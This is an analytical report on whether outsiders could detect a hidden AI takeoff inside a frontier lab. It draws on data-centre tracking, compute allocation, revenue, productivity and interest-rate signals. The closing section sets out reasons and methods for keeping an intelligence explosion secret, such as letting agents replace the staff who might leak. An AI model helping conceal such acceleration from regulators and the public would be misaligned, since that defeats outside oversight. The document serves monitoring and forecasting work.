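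### From a contract to a trained model

A lab that wants more computing power usually signs a contract with a cloud company, which buys the chips and installs them in a data centre. The lab then divides that capacity among its customers, its experiments and training runs, and the AI agents that help its staff. Outsiders can often see the early steps in advance but usually learn of the later ones only afterwards.

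| Step | Typical time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to delivered capacity | 12 to 18 months (Anthropic) | Company filings and announcements |
| Empty land to first operation | Under two years at the largest sites | Permits and satellite images |
| Finished roof to first operation | About 5 months | Satellite images |
| Chip sale to working chip | 6 weeks to 6 months | Chip makers' accounts |
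| Start of training to a new leading model | About 3 months | Usually nothing |
| First serious internal use to public release | Weeks to months | The release itself |

The contract times come from *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if images show that the cooling or power equipment is still missing. The steps overlap, so the times can't be added together to get a total.

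A takeoff that surprised the lab itself would not show up in contracts the lab had signed a year earlier. It would have to rent extra chips at short notice, probably at high prices. Anthropic did something like this in the third quarter of 2026. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. Its computing costs rose 77% from the previous quarter, while its revenue rose only 47%.

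Outsiders might see similar rentals if a lab suddenly needed more chips for research. But Anthropic's revenue had jumped 144% in the quarter before, so having too little capacity to serve its customers would explain the rentals just as well. Because prices were high, Anthropic's costs also grew faster than its supply of chips.

### How Epoch AI measures data centres

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public tracker of AI data centres. It finds sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

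The cooling units reveal how much power the chips can use, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The whole site needs more, typically about 1.3 times as much, because cooling and lighting also use electricity.

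Epoch AI estimates the power of data centres from the cooling equipment outside them. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method does not cover some Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

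Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres that use them for backup need a permit, which usually lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. These figures help check estimates of a site's power use, but backup capacity can be well below peak demand, and plans change. Epoch had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

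Epoch then converts power into chips, using chip makers' sales and the type of chip each company buys. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI gives these figures for the five largest sites:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
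| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more electrical power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do less computation per watt. Someone who knew only the power use could easily rank the two sites wrongly.

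The tracker's 99 sites have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the same range applied to electricity, untracked data centres would have between 4 and 37 gigawatts. Many of these probably have less than 100 megawatts each, and sites of that size attract less attention.

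The industry's rapid growth also makes an acceleration harder to spot, because any extra construction for a takeoff would have to stand out against it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power every seven. When power doubles every ten months, an error of 1.4 times in a power estimate equals nearly five months of growth.

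Grid data are mainly useful for finding sites early. The grid operator MISO, for example, reported planned new loads in 2024, many of them large data centres. But a planned connection doesn't show how heavily the chips will be used. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, so a site that moved from the bottom of that range to the top could do about a third more work without any new construction.

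Paying customers may know somewhat more than the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images, but it sells its model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Matching chips to labs

A satellite image can't show who is using a building. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, the first of its Memphis data centres, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, and several labs can share a site.

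Epoch therefore estimates each lab's computing power separately, from company disclosures, reported spending and its data-centre research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
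| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the table's figure of 1.74 million against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives a figure about 30% higher than the power method.

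The estimate of Anthropic's capacity relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but the memo could also be wrong.

World totals are even less useful for watching a particular lab. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that chip makers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five labs in the table probably had access to less than half of that total, because cloud customers, smaller AI companies and uses such as recommending videos also need chips.

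### What one gigawatt could do

Outsiders who know that a lab has a new data centre with one gigawatt of IT power would want to know how much AI research it could do. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

An Nvidia GB200 chip uses about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, and has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, according to Epoch AI. One gigawatt can therefore power about 478,000 of these chips, or 1.21 million H100-equivalents. The Abilene data centre has almost this much computing power per gigawatt, so the conversion from power to chips is fairly reliable.

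The next step is much less certain. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. Frontier labs keep their parameter counts secret, and chips run well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time moving data. If the model uses 200 billion parameters and the chips reach 10% of their peak speed, the site could process about 600 million tokens a second.

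How many agents this could support depends on how fast they work. If each one processed 50 tokens a second without a break, the site could run 12 million. Real agents can be much slower. In a biology project described in Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. Each averaged just under three tokens a second, presumably because the agents spent much of their time waiting for databases and other tools. At that rate, the same site could run about 200 million agents.

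Even a tenth of the site could run 1.2 million of the faster agents, and Epoch's method could easily miss a tenth of a gigawatt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appears to have used less than that. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged roughly 1.25 gigawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year to rent, or $130 million for the 88 hours that its agents spent on the proof. The proof cost "millions of dollars", and if that was less than $13 million, the project used less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

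An observer might try to estimate the computing power left for research by subtracting what customers use from the total. Anthropic does not report how many tokens it sells, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Sacra gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay by usage. That suggests these customers spent about $13.4 billion in the quarter. List prices run from $2 per million input tokens on a cheaper model to $50 per million output tokens on the most expensive, with discounts for repeated text. At an average of $2 per million, customers would have bought 6.7 quadrillion tokens.

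The table shows how much capacity that would take, assuming GB200 chips throughout. The speeds, model sizes and average prices are illustrative.

| Case | Share of peak speed | Parameters used | Average price per million tokens | Capacity needed for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10% | 200 billion | $2 | 1.4 GW |
| Lowest | 20% | 100 billion | $5 | 0.14 GW |
| Highest | 5% | 400 billion | $1 | 11 GW |
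| Low, large model at a high price | 20% | 400 billion | $5 | 0.6 GW |
| High, small model at a low price | 5% | 100 billion | $1 | 2.8 GW |

The two extreme cases are unlikely, because a lab would normally charge more for a larger model. The last two rows allow for this and still differ by a factor of five.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter. At OpenAI's 2025 cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 3 gigawatts. Subtracting the customers' share leaves between 0.2 and 2.4 gigawatts for research, or 7% to 80% of the total. This range is too narrow because it leaves out subscribers and free users, and because Anthropic probably had less than 3 gigawatts, given how expensive its short-term rentals were. A lab could double its research computing within that range without outsiders noticing.

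### How labs have divided their computing power

Leaked and published accounts arrive late, but they give a better idea than subtraction does of how a lab divides its computing power between R&D (experiments and training) and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, out of a cloud computing bill of roughly $7 billion.

Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch calculated this figure from the models that OpenAI released or described between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, excluding the trial runs that prepare for a final one. The other 90% went on experiments, making training data, basic research and other development work. An outsider who estimated OpenAI's research effort from the size of its released models would have missed most of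 it.

The total is uncertain too. Another Epoch AI analysis cites reports of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", a category whose exact meaning is unclear. It also found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a lab can evidently release a better model without a bigger final training run.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, so R&D took about 60% of the two combined.

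Anthropic's filings for its public share sale added quarterly totals in October and November 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter and revenue was $11.6 billion. Sacra notes that the cost includes more than serving customers, so dividing revenue by it does not give a profit margin on sales. Strauss and O'Reilly found that the company left out how many tokens it had processed and how much of its contracted capacity was delivered or in use.

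The filings may still help outsiders estimate how much computing goes to R&D. Palazzolo's article in The Information is headlined *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin is the share of revenue left after the computing cost of serving paying customers, serving them cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, and roughly 70% of the computing bill went on other things, mostly R&D. But companies define margins in several ways, and a different definition could change the 70% figure a lot.

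The filings are more informative about the future, but readers have added up the commitments differently. From the October filing, Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion of planned spending on computing and infrastructure, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. According to Sacra, the November amendment brought it to $895 billion, including leases that had not yet started. Only $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and some payments run to 2045.

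Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan. The orders could therefore reflect an expected takeoff, but they would also make sense for a company whose revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. Because a lab orders chips for the needs it expects, a large order is better evidence of its expectations than of its current rate of progress.

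### Whether a takeoff would need more chips

A software-driven takeoff could run on chips that a lab already has, in which case satellite images and financial accounts would show nothing unusual. The main objection is that researchers, human or AI, need computing power for their experiments. If a lab had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. To keep accelerating, the lab would have to buy far more chips, and outsiders could see the orders and the power use.

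How much this matters depends on how easily extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output *R*, with labour *L* and computing power *K* equally important at the start, is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If AI multiplies a lab's research labour by ten while its computing power stays the same, the formula gives these results:

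| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times |

When σ is below 1, adding labour without adding computing power can raise a lab's output only up to a limit. At 0.5, for example, that limit is twice the original output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate σ, a measure of how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a software-driven takeoff could go ahead on existing chips. The second model accounts for the growing computing power needed to experiment on the largest AI models. It puts σ close to 0, which means extra AI researchers would achieve little without more computing power.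 The data are too limited to show which model is right, partly because companies rarely publish how much computing power or pay goes to research.

Past progress in algorithms gives some support to those who expect a bottleneck. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design to the Transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scales, so labs might have gained much less from them if computing power had not been growing. The estimate relies on extrapolation and does not cover the reasoning models that sped up public progress in 2024.

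*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human labour. By its rough calculation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, the gain per point has been about 9%. This suggests that progress could not yet accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain had been rising and did not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

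Some models favourable to a software-driven takeoff leave out shortages of computing power. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better software lets the same chips do more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper examines whether AI labour can replace human labour. It explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for experiments or training, so it helps explain how a lab could run a huge AI workforce on existing chips, but not whether that workforce could test its ideas. Chan and colleagues reviewed the research in September 2026 and found mixed evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck.

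Even if compute is a real bottleneck, a takeoff might not be visible, because a lab can get more R&D compute without buying chips. OpenAI could have doubled its R&D compute in 2025 by cutting off every customer. That would have been obvious and would have worked only once, but a smaller shift of compute from customers to R&D would be much harder to see. Better algorithms also reduce the compute some experiments need, and AI researchers might choose better experiments.

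Ordinary growth in computing power could hide much more. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If σ is 0.5, the formula above implies that a lab with ten times the research labour needs only 76% more computing power to triple its research output. At OpenAI's rate of growth, that would arrive in about five months under contracts the lab had already signed. If σ is close to 0, tenfold research output needs ten times the computing power, which would take about 20 months at the same rate. A lab that wanted it sooner would have to place orders that outsiders could notice.

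AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes how a lab might divide its computing power during a takeoff. The leading company uses only 5% to 10% of its computing power to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments and 20% to make training data. The share used to serve customers falls to about 20%. That is still more than 20 times as much computing power as they received in 2024, so customers might not notice that most of the growth has gone elsewhere.

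Companies might also be unable to build more data centres quickly. By June 2026, capital spending at five of the largest cloud and technology companies was on course to exceed the cash their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If money, power or chip supply limited new building, a lab that badly needed more chips would have to outbid other users for existing ones. Outsiders would then see chip rental prices rise before they saw any new buildings.

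If computing power is a strong bottleneck on AI progress, a takeoff would be easier to see but also slower, whereas a weak bottleneck would allow a faster takeoff that needed few extra chips. Computing data are therefore most useful for detecting the kind of takeoff that is less likely to happen in secret. A year without unusual chip orders should reassure outsiders only if they already have good reason to think the bottleneck is strong.

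### What would make the signal clearer

Outsiders would get a better signal if a lab began to ration customers' usage while its capacity was growing. Rationing alone is common when demand for a popular product outgrows supply. It would be more suspicious if the lab tightened usage limits or raised prices when demand was steady and it had just opened a large data centre. A new model that needed much more computing power per answer could have the same effect, so outsiders would need to compare limits on the same model over time.

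Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give little sign that it was moving chips from customers to research. Sacra reports that the company's price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the previous quarter. A lab that wanted more chips for research would be unlikely to encourage customers to use more of them. However, more efficient models could have freed enough chips for both, and competition may have left Anthropic little choice about its prices.

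Audited figures would help more. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that US regulators already make oil and gas producers report their output, average price and average cost, using common definitions. They propose similar rules for tokens and computing capacity. They want to protect investors, but the same figures would narrow the estimate of how much capacity is left for research. If outsiders knew that Anthropic had 3 gigawatts, give or take 10%, and that customers used 1.4, give or take 20%, the remainder would be between 1.0 and 2.2 gigawatts, instead of between 0.2 and 2.4.

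A direct breakdown would be better still, and companies can publish one. Epoch AI separated R&D compute from other spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, using the documents they published when they sold shares. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to go further and report how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. Spending on running AI models matters most here, because AI agents could come to use most of a lab's R&D compute while the total grew steadily.

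Such figures would still arrive late. Anthropic published its results for July to September on 2 November, only about a month after the quarter ended, but a change in early July would still have taken four months to reach the public. The quarterly total would also have combined that change with two months of later spending.

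## What revenue, jobs and economic statistics reveal

A lab earns money from a better model only once it sells the model or something the model produces. Customers may then get more done, and some months later government statisticians may measure the extra output. Each step adds a delay and makes it more likely that other changes in the economy will mask the effects of a takeoff or produce similar ones.

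### From a better model to a productivity figure

The publication delays below follow fairly regular timetables. The times for adopting AI and reorganising work are rough judgements.

| Step | Rough delay |
|---|---|
| First serious internal use to public release | Weeks to about four months, or longer if the lab withholds the model |
| Release to regular use by a business | A day for some existing customers, many months for some new ones |
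| Regular use to reorganised work | Months to years |
| Sale to a lab's published revenue | One to four months, if the lab publishes quarterly accounts |
| Extra output to the first productivity figure | One to four months |
| First productivity figure to a revised one | One month to several years |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the official US figure on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. The 3.6% is an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output per hour rose about 0.9% in those three months and 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

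First estimates can change a lot. In August, Newsroom America reported annualised second-quarter growth of 1.4%, but by November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

Suppose a takeoff begins in January and the lab releases each improvement four months after making it. Customers get January's improvements in May. If businesses need another six months to put them to work, output starts to rise in November, and the first productivity figure that includes the rise comes out the following February. By then, a six-month takeoff would have been over for seven months. If the takeoff had instead continued, with progress starting at twice the pre-takeoff pace and doubling in speed every four months, the lab would have made about eight years of progress at the pre-takeoff pace by that February.

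Even then, the effect could be too small to notice. If the new models let an extra 5% of workers do their jobs 10% faster, output per hour rises by 0.5%. Over a year, that adds half a percentage point to growth, less than the 0.7-point revision to the second-quarter figure. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has also grown consistently since the pandemic, so a few good quarters would not stand out.

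Research that stays inside a lab barely affects these statistics. National statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself at what it cost. If AI agents made a lab's research ten times as productive with the same chips and staff, measured output would hardly change until the lab sold something better.

### Adoption and jobs

Surveys of AI use come out faster than productivity figures, but they count users without measuring how good the models are. A shop that drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that runs a thousand agents each count as one user. In early December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. That was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

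Adoption figures also depend on how adoption is defined. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Asking people instead of firms gives a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

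A change in a survey's wording can look like an acceleration in AI adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it began asking about any business function. The measured share of firms using AI rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year. Some of that doubling was real growth, but the broader question probably accounts for much of it.

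Companies are using AI more widely, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37% in McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*.

Layoffs are a worse guide to AI progress than adoption. Lichtenberg reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. That 97% drop does not reflect a decline in AI capability. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and these counts leave out jobs that companies never advertise.

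Firms may also wait to cut jobs that AI could already do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes Goldman Sachs research showing that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A wave of AI layoffs might therefore reflect the start of a recession more than the abilities of the latest models. The AI boom is also creating jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the industry's normal trend.

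### Revenue at the labs

Revenue responds sooner than productivity because customers can start paying on the day a model comes out. Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Labs often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). TMTPost reported that it reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month (*Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

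| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to late May | $9 billion to $47 billion | 39% |
| June to September | $47 billion to $71 billion | 11% |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% |

Someone using revenue to detect a takeoff would have been most alarmed in the spring and much calmer by the autumn, when revenue growth had slowed. Yet METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

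Revenue depends partly on how many chips a lab has to serve customers and on prices, which Anthropic had cut. Growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing announcing October's surge also warned that growth might slow sharply.

Adding the labs' revenues together can create a false alarm, because the total can grow faster each year even when no lab's growth rate has risen. Todd found that combined revenue at the frontier labs, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. If one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year, and that of a rival starting with a tenth of the total grows tenfold every year,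 their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Todd proposed watching whether Anthropic kept up its faster growth or slowed towards OpenAI's rate. It had mostly slowed by the third quarter, when it grew 47%, a rate of about 4.6-fold a year.

The next table compares what outsiders would probably see in each case.

| Measure | No acceleration | Takeoff with the new models withheld | After wide release of those models |
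|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | Steady rise | Steady rise | Rise well above businesses' own forecasts |
| Labour productivity | Noisy growth of a few per cent a year | No visible difference | Several unusually strong quarters, starting months later |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | Rise and fall with the economy | No visible difference, except perhaps at the lab | Probably higher, especially in a recession |
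| Lab revenue | Fast growth that slows with size | Slower if research takes chips from customers, faster if the lab sells the new models' output | Renewed fast growth, if the lab has enough chips |

### Hiring, chip rents and share prices

Job advertisements can change within days of a decision inside a lab. A lab whose AI could do junior engineers' work might stop advertising for them, or it might hire more people because each researcher could direct more agents. Weak junior hiring would also be poor evidence because unemployment is already higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole. It would be stronger evidence if one lab stopped hiring junior researchers while rivals with similar finances kept recruiting them.

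Chip rents respond nearly as quickly and are more closely tied to the research itself. Todd argues that the price of computing power should move towards the value of the work AI can do with it. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026 and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, companies would have good reason to bid far more than $2. Rents usually fall about 30% a year, but they had risen 30% in four months. The popularity of coding agents could explain that increase without a takeoff, since customers and labs bid for the same chips.

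Share prices are the fastest signal, but they are very hard to interpret. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record. METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic that same day, and productivity growth was 3.6%, against a forecast of 2.8%. An observer who treated AI shares as a measure of AI progress would instead have concluded that progress was slowing.

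Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Investors could have sold for any of these reasons even if they believed that AI was improving faster than ever.

A takeoff could push AI shares up or down. Investors might expect enormous profits, or they might fear that governments would impose controls or that better algorithms would reduce demand for chips. In November, they also had few direct ways to invest in the labs. Anthropic was still preparing its share sale, so investors who wanted a stake could buy shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which have many other businesses.

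### What interest rates could show

Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) depend less on any one company's profits. *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that these rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers must offer more interest to persuade them to lend.

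In the standard economic model, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where ρ measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30%, it would be 31%.

The effect is much smaller if investors are unsure what will happen. A bond that pays $1 in ten years should cost the average of its values in the futures they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In this example, the bond is worth 74 cents with normal growth, 4.5 cents with 30% growth, and nothing if humanity dies out before it pays.

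| Investors' chance of ten years of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the interest rate to about 4%. So if investors thought transformative AI was possible but unlikely, rates would rise by only about a percentage point. Government borrowing, central bank policy or the cost of financing data centres could have the same effect.

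In 2023, Chow and colleagues suggested that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low either because transformative AI was decades away or because markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Their later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), studies how asset prices could help forecast its arrival. Rates from 2023 are weak evidence of what investors expect now.

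Economists disagree about how people would respond to the prospect of transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the response would depend on the kind of growth AI brings. People would have less reason to save if AI mainly gave them more of what they already buy, but they might save more to afford something new and valuable, such as treatments that greatly extended life. People who fear extinction might also keep saving in case it doesn't happen.

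Competition for wealth could push interest rates up much further. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which richer households get control of more AI labour when it arrives. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. As in the simpler model, rates rise because households expect transformative AI, whether or not anyone has built it.

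That dependence on beliefs is a more basic problem for detecting a hidden takeoff than the size of the effect. Investors who don't know that a lab's research has sped up can't price it into bonds. Staff who do know could bet on higher rates, but their savings are tiny compared with a US government bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars. They would also profit only once other investors agreed with them. And if they expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, the winnings might not be worth much to them.

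### Whether a takeoff would need customers

These delays would matter less if AI could not get very far without working in the wider economy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not by itself produce superintelligence across most fields. AI gets good at what it can practise, and labs lack the data to let it practise most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing so.

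Reed argues that even a vast improvement in algorithms does not help where the relevant data do not exist, in response to the common claim that better algorithms will learn from much less data. Simulations have a similar problem, because an AI cannot easily tell whether its simulated customers behave like real ones. Some of the information appears only when real people choose what to buy. An isolated AI could therefore keep improving its test scores without getting better at real work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

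Some evidence supports this. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. The top models on Epoch's index also fell short on Epoch's own work. If Reed is right, a lab that wanted broadly superhuman AI would first have to deploy its models in many industries. Outsiders could then see the contracts and revenue, and in many cases test the models, well before the AI had mastered most jobs.

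The argument's main weakness, when applied to a hidden takeoff, is that AI research may be an exception. Reed accepts that coding is unusually easy for AI to learn because the work itself is text. Labs also have their own code, past experiments and expert staff, so their models can practise much of AI research without outside customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

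A lab might also develop some dangerous abilities without many customers. Unreleased models have already solved a famous mathematical problem and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. For other kinds of work, a lab could practise with a few partner companies under confidential contracts that would not show up in national statistics.

Reed's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason a hidden takeoff would be limited than as a reason one could not start. AI research could become several times faster, and models superhuman at mathematics and hacking, before the lab needed many customers to make further progress.

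## What employees, leaks and rivals reveal

A lab might speed up its research for months without needing new customers, but some of its staff would notice. They could tell a journalist, a regulator or their next employer. Whether the public then learns of the takeoff depends on how many people know about it and whether anyone believes those who talk.

### The case for a secret takeoff

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons a company might hide a takeoff. Rivals who heard about it might speed up their own work, and a worried government might slow the company down or take it over. The government might also want the technology for its military and insist on secrecy. The company would probably tighten its security in any case, because a country that stole an AI that could do research could quickly catch up.

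A major speedup could also become easier to keep secret. Frontier labs now employ thousands of people, many of whom would know about it. If AI agents did most of the research, a small team could direct them, so fewer people would need to know. Employees can take what they know to a new employer or a reporter, while a company can restrict and monitor agents far more closely.

The more people who know a secret, the less likely it is to last. Suppose each person who knows has a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that it lasts six months is then about 0.25% with 1,000 people, 17% with 300 and 74% with 50. The real odds could be better or worse, since one disclosure might encourage others, but a company would choose its most trusted staff for the work.

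The essay's middle estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, within a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private companies have funded projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon natural gas project in Australia. A lab could also raise money by selling weaker models, or by giving a few very profitable industries limited access to better ones. Raising the money looks easier now than when the essay appeared in 2025, since Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 exceeded $10 billion.

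The essay answers the objections about staff and money most fully. The table adds likely replies to two others.

| Objection | Reply | How well the objection holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The more people know, the likelier a leak | AI agents could replace many of the people who would have known | Well at first, less well as AI does more of the research |
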